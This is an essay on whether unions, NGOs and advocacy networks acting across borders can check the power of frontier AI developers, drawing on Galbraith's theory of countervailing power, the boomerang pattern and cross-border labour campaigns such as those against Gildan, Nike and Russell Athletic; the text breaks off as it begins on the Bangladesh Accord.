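# Can transnational civil society act as a countervailing power to frontier AI developers?

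## Countervailing power and the AI developers it would have to check

Countervailing power is power that people organise to limit what a strong firm can do, when they deal with that firm or live with its effects. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term in *American Capitalism* (1952), thinking of steelworkers facing steel companies and grocery chains facing food manufacturers. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up, because a handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and sell access to them in much of the world. Transnational civil society, meaning the unions, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and advocacy networks that act together across national borders, is one possible check on these companies. These groups cannot pass laws and have very little money compared with the industry, and people who study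 them disagree about whether they can limit its power anyway.

### Galbraith's argument

Economists before Galbraith thought that a firm was restrained by its rivals. A mill owner who overcharged lost customers to other mills, and one who underpaid lost workers to them. By the middle of the twentieth century, though, three or four companies dominated many American industries and avoided competing on price, so on the older view very little restrained them. In a 1952 chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), Galbraith argued that the restraint now came from customers, suppliers and workers rather than from rivals.

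Galbraith argued that a firm with market power earns more than competition would allow, which gives those who trade with it both a reason to organise (self-defence) and a prize to organise for (a share of the excess). He therefore called countervailing power "self-generating". In the early 1920s, American steelworkers still worked a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed over. Customers could go to another mill, but workers usually could not move and needed a job. Galbraith credited the union that followed more to the steel companies' own power than to its organisers. He found support in farming, where small farmers had no excess profits to share and unions hardly existed. In California, which had large farms, farm workers kept trying to organise.

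The retail case better shows how leverage works day to day. A big chain could threaten to make the goods itself, or offer one manufacturer all its business in return for a lower price. More often, its buyers kept the manufacturer unsure of the next order. Factories had planned their production around that order, so the fear of losing it was usually enough.

Galbraith acknowledged that countervailing power sometimes fails. Car and oil companies had escaped pressure from big retailers by controlling distribution all the way to the customer. House buyers got little protection because builders were too small to bargain with suppliers of materials. Countervailing power also fails when demand exceeds supply, because sellers then don't need to please any particular buyer. This last limit matters for AI developers, who have often had more demand than computing capacity to serve it.

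Weak groups may also lack the minimum capacity needed to organise. Galbraith made it a prime duty of government to weaken excessive power or strengthen inadequate power, though Meissner (1953), reviewing his book, noted that readers could mistake the theory for a new laissez-faire in which governments leave the blocs to balance each other. The usual American example of such strengthening is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protected union organising. The Forge, a publication for organisers, adds the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which gave neighbourhood groups something to organise around by obliging banks to serve local communities. Andrias and Sachs, in *Constructing Countervailing Power*, want to extend the approach to tenants, debtors and welfare recipients, with laws that help such groups find funds, meeting places and information.

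All of these are national laws. A coalition of data workers in Kenya, consumer groups in Europe and engineers in California has no common legislature that could pass such laws for it. Meissner also warned that a power bloc may take over the government and use it to suppress its counterweights.

### Stigler's objection

George Stigler, an economist with far more faith in competition than Galbraith, attacked Galbraith's theory at the American Economic Association's meeting in December 1953. He complained that nobody had explained why two powerful blocs facing each other should "eliminate, and not merely redistribute, monopoly gains". *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a Trotskyist polemic that rejects Galbraith on other grounds, quotes the passage.

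Suppose one company makes a component for $2, manufacturers turn it into a finished product at no further cost, and the public buys 10 − P units at a price of P dollars. Under competition the price is $2 and people buy 8 units. A monopolist would charge $6, the price that maximises its profit of (P − 2)(10 − P). People then buy 4 units and the monopolist earns $16. If the manufacturers form a buying group to bargain with the monopolist, the most the two sides can earn together is still $16, and they earn it by charging the public the same $6, so they bargain only over how to split the $16.

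Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, argued that this is close to the normal result, since both sides profit from it and can reach it without an illegal agreement. She cited Dranove, Rothman and Toniatti, who found that mergers of middlemen lower consumer prices only under conditions that few markets meet, among them fierce competition further down the supply chain. In American health insurance, for example, studies she cites found that concentrated insurers paid hospitals less while patients' premiums went up.

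Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, an entry in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, was more guarded, because economists have no single accepted model of such bargaining. He did report models in which stronger buyers leave consumers worse off. The studies he reported of drug wholesaling and hospital services are more useful to campaigners. They found that large buyers won discounts only where suppliers competed with one another, so that the buyers could take their business elsewhere.

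In the reply that Vance quotes, Galbraith suspected his critics were right that chain stores passed on their savings because retailing was still competitive. He then judged countervailing power by social peace instead of consumer prices, and said that an end to disorder in the coalfields was well worth more expensive coal. Alexander opposes the theory as a guide to antitrust policy but accepts a version of this argument. She writes that legislators exempted unions and farm cooperatives from antitrust law because they put the living standards of those groups above competition.

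For AI, the objection seems to apply much more strongly to some demands than to others. A union that wins its members a larger share of a developer's revenue has redistributed a gain, and so has a publisher that wins a licence fee. People outside the bargain, such as someone a chatbot defames or a town whose electricity bills rise, benefit only if the demand concerns how the company treats them. Chip makers and cloud companies have the most market power over AI developers, but several of them also invest in the developers, and they have strong reason to settle for a share of the gain.

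### Pressure across borders

Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, defined transnational civil society as self-organised advocacy groups that act together across borders, voluntarily and without violence, for what they regard as the wider public interest. Unions fit this definition a little awkwardly because they also bargain for their own members, but they account for a large part of the record of cross-border action against companies. Price cautioned that governments, corporations and foundations fund some of these groups, which may undercut claims about their independence.

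The best-known account of how such groups get leverage comes from the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). They called it the boomerang pattern, and in its original form it runs between states:

1. A local group presses its own government for a change, and the government ignores or represses it.
2. The group takes its case to allies abroad, usually NGOs with access to a more responsive government.
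3. Those allies persuade that second government to act.
4. The second government presses the first from outside.

Keck and Sikkink identified four tactics that these networks use. Information politics means getting credible facts quickly to people who can use them. Symbolic politics means finding an image or story that makes a distant problem vivid. Leverage politics means recruiting someone more powerful who can penalize the target in ways the campaigners cannot. Accountability politics means holding a target to promises it has made, such as an AI company's published safety commitments.

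When a campaign targets a firm, the firm's head office, customers and shareholders can take the place of the second government. *Boomerang Politics* (den Hond and de Bakker, 2012) describes such a campaign against Gildan, a Canadian sportswear maker. Workers at its El Progreso factory in Honduras made no progress with local managers and turned to a Honduran monitoring group, which worked with the Maquila Solidarity Network in Canada. In January 2002 Canadian television reported eleven-hour shifts, compulsory pregnancy tests and the dismissal of workers who tried to unionise. Gildan denied it all. The campaign then brought in Amnesty International, Oxfam and an investment fund that held Gildan shares. Gildan adopted the industry's own labour standard, moved to a stricter one, closed the factory, and finally promised its former workers preference for jobs at another plant. During the campaign,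 much of the argument moved from shifts and pay to whose certificate was good enough.

Activists can also put pressure on a government through the firms that do business with it. In 1998 a subsidiary of IHC Caland, a Dutch supplier to the offshore oil industry, won a contract in the waters of Burma, where activists wanted foreign companies to stop doing business with the military regime. The company answered that a competitor would take the work if it didn't and that Dutch law did not forbid it. In 1999 it accepted a second contract. The campaigners then took their case to its shareholder meetings, to political parties and to the banks that financed it. In 2003 a new chief executive ruled out further Burmese contracts, though the company would finish the existing ones. The results of such campaigns depend partly on how exposed the target is to pressure and how united the campaigners are.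 McAteer and Pulver (2009), in *The Corporate Boomerang*, used both factors to explain why one shareholder campaign over oil in Ecuador did better than another.

Scholars use the term private politics for pressure on a firm that bypasses the state and the law. Den Hond and de Bakker keep the term but agree with the sociologist Sarah Soule that the boundary between private and public politics is artificial. The Dutch campaigners ignored that boundary and lobbied banks and political parties at the same time.

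What a group can do depends on the kind of power it holds. Marissa Brookes, a political scientist who found that labour alliances need a kind of power suited to the employer they face, distinguishes three:

- Structural power comes from a group's place in production. Dockworkers who refuse to unload a ship cost its owner money every hour.
- Institutional power comes from laws, courts, regulators or formal agreements. A works council with a legal right to consultation can ask a judge to halt a reorganisation.
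- Coalitional power comes from allies whom the firm needs. Students have no hold over a clothing brand until their university threatens to cancel its contract.

### The developers and what they depend on

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the strongest publicly available models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large general-purpose models. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind and release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so most of the relevant companies are subject first to American and Californian law.

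The developers have different sources of income, which affects how much pressure they feel. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can pay for AI out of those profits. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges businesses for access to its models. Anthropic relies more heavily on businesses and software developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an older business to fall back on, and both have needed very large sums from investors.

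Leverage means a cost that the target cannot cheaply avoid, so the ways round each dependency matter as much as the dependency itself.

| What developers need | Who can withhold it | The developer's way round |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers and engineers; contractors who label data and rate answers | Higher pay, other contractors, automation |
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them | Own designs, as at Google |
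| Electricity and sites | Utilities, landowners, local authorities | Another town or country |
| Capital | Shareholders, lenders, cloud companies | Other investors; profits from other products |
| Customers | Subscribers, businesses, governments | New customers, while demand is strong |
| Permission to operate | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Lobbying, appeals, launches elsewhere |

Ordinary people directly control only a little of this, mainly their own labour and subscriptions. For nearly everything else, campaigners have to persuade a company, an investor or a public authority to act, so most of their potential power is coalitional or institutional.

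Potential sources of countervailing power start from a weak position. In November 2024 the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, held a workshop on who might check the AI companies. Ibison, in *AI and countervailing power in the UK*, lists eight sources that the foundation put to participants, including government, civil society, competitors, whistleblowers and corporate governance. Participants thought that the companies' secrecy and a shortage of money hindered all eight. The European AI & Society Fund, one of the better-funded efforts Ibison cites, supports more than forty organisations with a little over €8 million, or roughly €200,000 each.

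The groups also had no shared demand. In the campaign for Britain's Online Safety Act, participants said, bereaved families, children's groups and fraud victims could all support a legal duty of care, but nobody at the workshop could name an equivalent for AI.

### What counts as a constraint

Campaigners seek several kinds of result, and some demand much less of a company than others. Price, following Keck and Sikkink, lists getting an issue on the agenda, changing what powerful actors say, and securing new procedures, new policies and changed behaviour. A campaign can do very well at the least demanding of these and still be far from changing what anyone does. For example, The Society Pages (2012), a sociology website, judged the viral campaign about the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony highly effective at gaining visibility.

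Countervailing power calls for a stricter test, under which a constraint counts when a firm makes a costly change in conduct that it would not otherwise have made, and the change lasts. An AI company that publishes a policy on military work has made only a verbal concession until it changes its conduct, for example by turning down a profitable contract because of that policy. To count as lasting, the change should survive after the publicity ends and, ideally, after a change of management.

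The hardest part is knowing what the firm would otherwise have done. Companies seldom admit that they gave in to pressure, and they sometimes present changes they had already planned as concessions. Internal documents and comparisons with similar firms that nobody targeted help. Timing is weaker evidence, but it is often the only evidence available.

Gildan's move to a stricter standard was a procedural change and would not pass the test on its own. The hiring promise comes closer, but the workers had already lost a factory. IHC Caland gave up future business after refusing to for five years. That looks like a real cost, but the decision came with a new chief executive and may have had other causes. If a rival had taken the Burmese work, as the company predicted, the campaign would have constrained IHC Caland without making the regime poorer. Such substitution should be judged separately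 from the campaign's effect on the firm.

Published cases also deserve some skepticism. Price acknowledged some merit in the complaint that researchers on transnational activism had neglected failures, and a tactic that worked once in twenty attempts will look effective if researchers write about only the success.

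## Three views of whether outside pressure can bind AI developers

Writers who want a check on AI developers disagree about how outside pressure has to work. Some think that workers, customers and the people whose writing trains the models can force a company to change by dealing with it directly. Others think that these groups get lasting results only when they persuade a legislature, a regulator or a court to act. More pessimistic writers doubt that civil society is strong enough to do either. Many writers hold parts of more than one view, and some of the best evidence against each view comes from people who mostly support it.

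### The case for direct pressure

The argument starts from how few people the developers can't do without. Brookings' *Researchers united* reports one technologist's guess that perhaps a hundred people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but companies still bid heavily for such people. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* on the blog Schneier on Security. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described companies that found it almost as hard to keep elite researchers as to hire them. Researchers who can quickly leave for a rival have leverage, though so far they have most clearly used it to raise their pay.

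Andrea Dehlendorf is a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the tech industry's power. She wants workers to use that power for public ends. In the institute's 2025 roadmap, she argues that a movement stretching from American engineers to data labellers in poorer countries "would provide a powerful check on the technology sector". The people who build and train the systems know them best, and many have said that their values conflict with their employers' decisions. Dehlendorf acknowledges that union density in the industry is "negligible" and that nobody has seriously tried to organise it at scale.

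Her examples of success are concessions from organizations that use AI rather than develop frontier models. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, stopped the rollout of software that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. In Pennsylvania, a public-sector union negotiated a worker board to oversee the state government's use of generative AI. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and won some contractual protection from film studios. These gains are real, but they would affect a developer only if many customers refused its products at once.

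Customers can leave much faster than workers can organise. In *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, published in the Irish Examiner, the historian Rutger Bregman backed a 2026 boycott of ChatGPT and argued that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. He thought campaigns against Facebook failed because quitting meant losing contacts and family photos. Cancelling a chatbot takes ten seconds, and rivals offer something about as good. But customers can return just as quickly, and a business that has built a model into its own software has far more to undo if it wants to leave.

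Campaigners can also pick demands small enough for a company to meet. Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, launched the group in 2024 to pursue "targeted incremental change". It planned to shame the least responsible developers into matching the industry standard, for instance by evaluating risks and reviewing safety before a release. The approach follows animal-rights groups that act as watchdogs over companies, a model Johnston discussed in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

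The comparison with animal welfare shows where the method might stop working. A company usually gives in when holding out would cost more. A restaurant chain that switches to cage-free eggs can work out the extra cost in advance, and so can a developer that agrees to publish a safety report. But a developer that delays a model by six months may lose a market, and few campaigns could make refusing cost more than that. Competition between developers does help campaigners in one way, because even a short disruption may hurt a company trying to stay ahead. But even if campaigners won many small concessions, that would be little evidence that the same groups could win a large one.

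### Collective bargaining over information

Developers also need data to train their models. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that the people who produce this data bargain over it collectively.

Vincent and colleagues start with an old problem in economics. Information can cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero and its producers earn very little. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting insights from large amounts of text have limited the damage. AI removes much of that difficulty, and it can use the facts and ideas in a work, which copyright doesn't protect. The gains then go to whoever has the most capital to exploit the information. At the extreme, Vincent and colleagues fear a "capital singularity",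 in which wealth and control over information end up with very few actors, or with one.

Producers would do better by bargaining together. Suppose access to the archives of ten newspapers is worth $100 million to a developer, but any nine are worth $99 million because the papers cover much the same events. A newspaper that threatens to withdraw on its own can demand at most $1 million, so ten separate deals bring in at most $10 million. If the ten sell only as a group, they can demand up to $100 million, because without a deal the developer would lose access to all the archives.

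Under the proposal, such bargaining would work roughly as follows:

1. Producers such as journalists, scientists and artists pool the rights to their information in a joint venture, or hand them to an intermediary they trust. Consumers and local communities could do the same with the data they generate.
2. They close the free routes as far as they can, by publishing and licensing their work in ways that stop companies from training on it without a deal.
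3. The intermediary negotiates with the developer over payment, limits on what the developer may do with the material, and reports on how it uses it.
4. Researchers supply tools that estimate how much a body of data improves a model and that track where the data came from, so that both sides can judge whether an offer is fair.

Competition law is an obstacle to the first step, because sellers who agree to deal only as a group can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues say this legal problem may be the most basic one they face. They want competition authorities in the United States, Canada and the European Union to declare such ventures lawful. They prefer bargaining to ordinary regulation partly because AI companies have so much political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders, but their plan cannot get very far until those governments act.

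Stigler's objection would apply if producers obtained only payment. Limits on how a developer may use the material could protect outsiders, but producers would have to give up some money to get those limits, and it isn't obvious that they would.

Withholding data may also give many producers less leverage than the proposal suggests. In a hypothetical example from *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, written for the conditions of 2026, one person's contribution to a dataset from ten people might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, while the same contribution to a dataset from ten million might add 0.001 points. The guide describes rare data, and the scarce data that developers use to evaluate models, as more promising, which suggests that a few hundred specialists in an unusual disease could have more leverage than a million bloggers.

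### The case that pressure has to reach the state

The AI Now Institute's roadmap also gives a strong argument against relying on direct deals. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. A year later they reported some internal testing but could not show that it had reduced the underlying risks. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety documentation, saying the model was not at the frontier. The institute concluded that companies have little incentive to keep such promises "absent the foundation of enforceable law".

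Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, gives a more general reason in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025): "users have interest but no leverage; tech companies have leverage but no interest" in restraining themselves at the expense of their profits. One user leaving makes no difference to a company with hundreds of millions of others.

Chesterman thinks organised users could narrow the gap. He says privacy campaigns moved markets "at least modestly", and some companies now advertise their data protection. If people could see how much electricity and water an AI system consumed, they might choose differently, and companies might respond. But he judges that "market mechanisms will not be enough" and turns to government action. He sees a strong argument that companies too big to regulate are simply too big, and he discusses antitrust suits in the United States and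 the extra duties the EU places on the largest platforms.

On this view, campaigners still matter a great deal because legislatures seldom act unprompted. Chesterman takes the historical argument from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's book *Power and Progress* (2023). In America's Gilded Age, railway, oil and steel companies grew enormously rich. Investigative journalists and organised labour drove a political movement against them that led to antitrust law and limits on campaign finance. The campaigners needed government because they could embarrass an oil company but had no power to break it up themselves.

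He also reviews campaigns that never got that far. Between the 1920s and the 1940s, British and American internationalists tried to put military aviation, and later atomic energy, under international control. Their proposals had wide support for a time, and planners of the post-war order seriously discussed an international air force. But governments kept control of the weapons and accepted much weaker oversight of civil aviation and nuclear power.

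Lawmakers sometimes say they depend on outside groups. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) surveyed twelve decision makers, including a senator it calls Cameron. Cameron said of interest groups that, with so many issues and conflicting views, "it would be impossible to consider all of the important nuances without their help". But he is one anonymous politician, and he was talking about interest groups in general, which include the industry's own.

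Campaigners can sometimes use the law without winning new legislation. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, finds that companies building data centres often consult residents, but that "information is gathered, but power is not shared". It recommends community benefit agreements, which are contracts that residents negotiate with a developer and can enforce, covering things like local jobs or environmental protection. It adds that the results depend heavily on how strong the community was to begin with.

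This view is weakest in assuming that governments are willing to act. Chesterman himself observes that most states outside the EU had been wary of new AI laws because they feared losing ground to competitors, and that only China had broken up its big tech companies, at enormous cost to their shareholders. He writes that institutions like the journalism and organised labour behind the Gilded Age reforms "barely exist today".

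### The case that civil society is too weak

Pessimists can point first to money. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. The European AI & Society Fund's support for all its organisations is less than those four companies spent every 15 minutes in 2025. Campaigners can embarrass a company without outspending it, but they need to keep up with its spending when the argument moves to a legislature. Bregman says OpenAI helped launch a $125 million political fund to stop American states from regulating AI.

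Governments, meanwhile, want what the developers sell. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) draws on international political economy, the study of how states and markets shape each other. Scholars in that field argue that states often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to constrain them, and Reis thinks this helps explain why efforts to govern AI have been so uneven. If she is right, the boomerang pattern has a problem at its third step, because the government that campaigners hope to recruit may be a major customer of the developer. Reis draws a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that some AI workers should count as geopolitical actors in their own right because governance alone can't be relied on.

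The companies also take part in the forums where governments discuss how to regulate them. Erman and Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, wrote about this in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They start from the familiar complaint that ordinary citizens have almost no say in international institutions. Scholars had hoped that NGOs and social movements could partly make up for this by speaking for the people affected and monitoring the powerful. Erman and Furendal warn against too much optimism about this in AI governance, because the most prominent non-state actors there are the tech companies.

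Erman and Furendal distinguish three kinds of authority that organisations outside government can have. Epistemic authority comes from being a trusted judge of what counts as knowledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have it because they publish much of the research that regulators read. Market authority comes from economic weight, and Microsoft has it through its investment in OpenAI. Moral authority comes from pursuing goals that most people regard as good, and it is the main kind that NGOs such as AlgorithmWatch have. A forum open to "non-state actors" therefore admits the companies along with their critics, and the companies have two kinds of authority that most of the critics lack. OpenAI's chief executive advised a US Senate subcommittee and met lawmakers and several European leaders in private. Erman and Furendal say that, at worst, such access leads to regulatory capture, in which an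 industry comes to control the rules meant for it.

Their central claim is about who has the right to govern. They define a "democratic agent" as one that makes decisions on behalf of people who have authorised it, either by voting or through a body they elected. Tech companies have no such authorisation, but they could still become "agents of democracy" by sincerely practising values such as transparency and accountability. Civil society groups have somewhat better prospects of being authorised. States gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states carry out humanitarian law, and they might one day give an NGO a similar role in AI.

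This argument supports pessimism less than it may seem to. A union can stop work without a democratic mandate, and even a perfect mandate may not give an NGO any means of making anyone listen. (Critics make the same complaint about NGOs' mandates.) The EU also passed the AI Act in 2024 despite OpenAI's lobbying, so the companies' presence may have softened binding law but did not prevent it. Erman and Furendal do establish that access to a forum is a poor measure of influence, since the companies have it too.

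Pessimists answer the argument about scarce staff more directly. Only 1.3 per cent of workers in America's professional and technical services belong to a union, according to IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*. The article adds that many tech workers chose their careers because they thought technology could benefit society, which can make them more willing to act together when they believe it is doing harm. But *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a threat to resign works only if the company can't get the work done without them. The threat weakens as AI takes over more of the work of junior safety researchers, whose scarcity, the post suggested, might last only another twelve to eighteen months.

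### Five questions on which the views part

These positions lead to different expectations about what campaigns have achieved and what they can achieve against AI developers.

| Question | If direct pressure works | If pressure must reach the state | If civil society is too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did past campaigns change conduct or only statements? | Conduct, at least on narrow demands | Mostly statements, until law backed them | Statements, or changes that cost the firm little |
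| Did they need the state? | Often not | Yes, for anything costly and lasting | Yes, and states acted mainly for their own reasons |
| Do coalitions control anything developers cannot replace? | Yes: scarce staff, paying customers, rare data | Very little, but courts and regulators do | No, or not for long |
| Do rivals undo a concession? | Not if campaigners can press each of a few firms | Yes, unless one rule binds them all | Yes, and firms weaken or escape the rules as well |
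| Do coalitions stay united? | Yes, around a simple demand | Long enough to pass a law and see it enforced | No: money and differing aims pull them apart |

Older campaigns can provide a good deal of evidence on the first two questions if the cases are sorted carefully. Suppose a boycott forces a company to sign a contract with a union, and a court later makes the company honour it. This case would support Dehlendorf on how to get a company to negotiate, since direct pressure won the contract, and Chesterman on how to make it keep its commitments, since the state enforced the contract.

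Whether developers can replace what a coalition withholds depends on the AI industry itself and may change quickly. This question matters more than the others to anyone who expects governments to side with the companies, because a coalition that controls something indispensable can bargain even with a hostile government. A coalition without that control has to find an ally who has it.

There are few frontier AI developers, so a campaign could in principle pressure every one of them, which nobody could do with thousands of garment factories. But a boycott in Europe or a strike in California gives campaigners no leverage over copies of rival Chinese open-weight models already in circulation.

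The groups in a coalition against AI developers want different things. Data workers want better pay, publishers want licence fees, residents want a data centre built somewhere else, and some safety campaigners want development to stop. A developer can settle with the publishers for a sum that is small for a company its size. If the fees rise with its revenue, the publishers have a reason to hope it grows.

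## What cross-border labour campaigns have won from multinational firms

Most cross-border union campaigns to win concessions from companies fail. Brookes and McCallum (2017) concede this in *The New Global Labour Studies*, responding to the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who had accused their field of false optimism. By 2017 companies had signed more than 115 global framework agreements, in which a firm promises an international union federation that it will respect basic labour rights wherever it operates. Yet the unionised share of the workforce kept falling almost everywhere, even for some of the unions most committed to working across borders. A few campaigns did change what large firms do and pay for, and researchers have measured some of the results.

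### Brookes's conditions for success

Marissa Brookes, the political scientist who distinguishes structural, institutional and coalitional power, has spent years compiling a database of cross-border labour campaigns. The database can show which tactics unions use and how employers respond, but any success rate drawn from it would probably be too high, because failed campaigns leave fewer records.

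Her explanation of success comes from a few campaigns that she studied closely. Brookes (2013), in *Transnational Labor Alliances*, her doctoral thesis, drew on fieldwork on campaigns in shipping, retail, private security and luxury hotels between 1995 and 2010. She concluded that an alliance can't succeed without all of the following:

- Coordination within each union, so that members, local officers and national leaders back the same plan.
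- Coordination between the unions in different countries, so that promises of support turn into action at the right time.
- A kind of power that fits the employer and the setting, and so threatens something the employer needs to make money.

*The New Politics of Transnational Labor* (Brookes, 2019) compares six of these campaigns in pairs, each pair from a similar kind of work. One pair consists of two dock disputes that ended differently. In 1995 employers in the port of Liverpool dismissed about 500 dockers who had refused to cross a picket line. Dockers around the world struck or delayed ships in support, but the men's union never made the dispute official, partly because British law restricts solidarity action. The Liverpool dockers gave up in early 1998 without getting their jobs back. That April the Australian company Patrick dismissed about 1,400 dockers overnight. Their union backed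 them, dockers in Los Angeles refused to unload a ship that replacement workers had loaded, and Australian courts ordered Patrick to take the workforce back. The victory was partial, because the union then accepted hundreds of redundancies in the settlement.

Six campaigns are limited evidence for calling these conditions necessary. The condition about power may also be circular, because it is easy to decide that a tactic was right for an employer after the employer has given in. Brookes' emphasis on the employer's core material interests reduces this problem, since an outsider can often estimate beforehand what a stoppage or a lost contract would cost. The dock disputes also suggest that even extensive foreign support may achieve little when the central union is divided.

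### What lasted after the campaigns ended

In 2019 Brookes led a review for USAID, the American government's aid agency, of the evidence on how four campaigns had turned out years later. Bama Athreya, who worked on the review, described its lessons in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Here is the evidence that transnational campaigns on human rights issues can really work*.

In Cambodia, Raffles hotel staff went on strike in 2004 over service charges that the hotels collected from guests. Raffles dismissed hundreds of them but took them back after unions abroad organised a boycott. Athreya reports that the workers have protected their gains for many years because they built power locally. Colombian flower workers, by contrast, still struggled to keep small wins.

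The American clothing company Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras in 2009, soon after its workers unionised. Students persuaded nearly a hundred universities to end their licensing deals with Russell, which then agreed to open a new factory, rehire about 1,200 workers and accept the union. When Gildan closed its Honduran factory, the workers got only preference for jobs at another plant. Russell's workers had a much more valuable ally in the universities, which could cut off the company's sales of college sportswear.

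The fourth campaign concerned the tyre maker Bridgestone-Firestone's rubber plantation in Liberia. Edwin Cisco, a Liberian union leader, told the review's organisers that unions had once had no role in the country's civic life, and that people now expected the government to consult them, though it didn't always do so. On the plantation, the company partly bypassed the union. Solidarity Center's *Global Labor Leaders Learn, Grow, Unite* describes its increasing use of contract workers, who earn less and have fewer protections than its unionised employees. More than 90 per cent of the contract workers voted to form their own union, but almost nine months later that union still had no agreement.

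Athreya argues from the four cases that success went beyond a campaign's stated demands, and that activists gained from taking part even where they missed their targets. She had worked on three of the four campaigns, which gave her unusual knowledge of them but also a reason to judge them favourably. Stronger local unions may well help in the next dispute, but they don't show that a company changed its conduct. Four cases from four very different industries also can't show how often campaigns work.

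### Wages and factory closures in Indonesia

A campaign's effect is easier to measure when there are many workplaces and activists target only some of them. Indonesia in the 1990s comes close to this. Campaigners such as the American Jeffrey Ballinger accused Nike's Indonesian suppliers of paying less than the legal minimum wage, and the pressure soon spread to Reebok and Adidas. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions and industries with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began.

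Suppose pay rose by 60 per cent at exporting shoe factories in districts where Nike bought its shoes, and by 40 per cent at similar factories elsewhere. The method would attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the campaigns. It assumes that wages in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the campaigns, which is plausible for neighbouring exporters but impossible to prove.

Harrison and Scorse found large real wage increases at the firms that activists targeted. In a 2004 version of their paper, they estimated that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose by 50 per cent, but that figure combines the effects of the campaigns and a steep rise in the minimum wage. They also found lower profits, less investment and a greater chance that smaller plants would close, but no significant effect on employment. Some targeted plants closed, but the surviving ones hired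 enough workers to offset the losses.

In *Improving the conditions of workers*, Harrison and Scorse (2005) could compare the campaigns with the minimum wage law because the law applied to every factory in Indonesia. They estimated that minimum wage increases reduced unskilled employment across manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points, while activism did not significantly reduce employment in textiles, footwear and clothing. They attributed the lack of significant job losses from activism partly to growing demand for Indonesian exports. Campaigners can't count on growing demand, and the same wage rise might eliminate more jobs in a shrinking industry.

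*Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, cites a less favourable study by Ryo Makioka, in which targeted Indonesian firms cut employment by 30 per cent. It attributes the fall to a mixture of minimum wage laws, higher voluntary pay and higher standards. The evidence that wages rose is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody lost a job. The factories bore the cost in lower profits, although the campaigners' main target had been Nike.

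### What codes and audits did on their own

Nike and its competitors responded to such campaigns with codes of conduct for their suppliers and sent auditors to check whether factories followed them. Richard Locke, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, persuaded Nike to share its audit results. In 2007 he published, with Fei Qin and Alberto Brause, an analysis of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Conditions at nearly 80 per cent of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse over time, despite the money and staff Nike had put into the programme.

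Audits were also poor at detecting problems. Locke and Monica Romis visited two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had received similar audit scores. Conditions were much worse at one than at the other, where workers earned more, had a say in how they organised their work and did little forced overtime.

Locke found that conditions improved considerably where Nike also helped suppliers to schedule work and raise quality, because chaotic production was one cause of excessive overtime. Suppliers in countries with a stronger rule of law did better too. But the brands caused part of the problem. A buyer that changes an order at the last minute, or insists on a lower price, makes it harder for the factory to obey the buyer's own code. A factory auditor can record the overtime but has no authority over the buyer's purchasing department.

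In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013), Locke argued that private programmes work best alongside government regulation. His evidence supports the view that voluntary concessions need legal backing, but it comes from programmes that companies designed and ran themselves, so it is much less informative about contracts that unions can enforce.

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

The best-known test of such a contract followed the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories. The collapse, on 24 April 2013, killed 1,133 workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, and *Multi-stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza (2019)* recounts that managers told garment workers to come in anyway or lose their jobs. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under an industry code without establishing that the building was dangerous.

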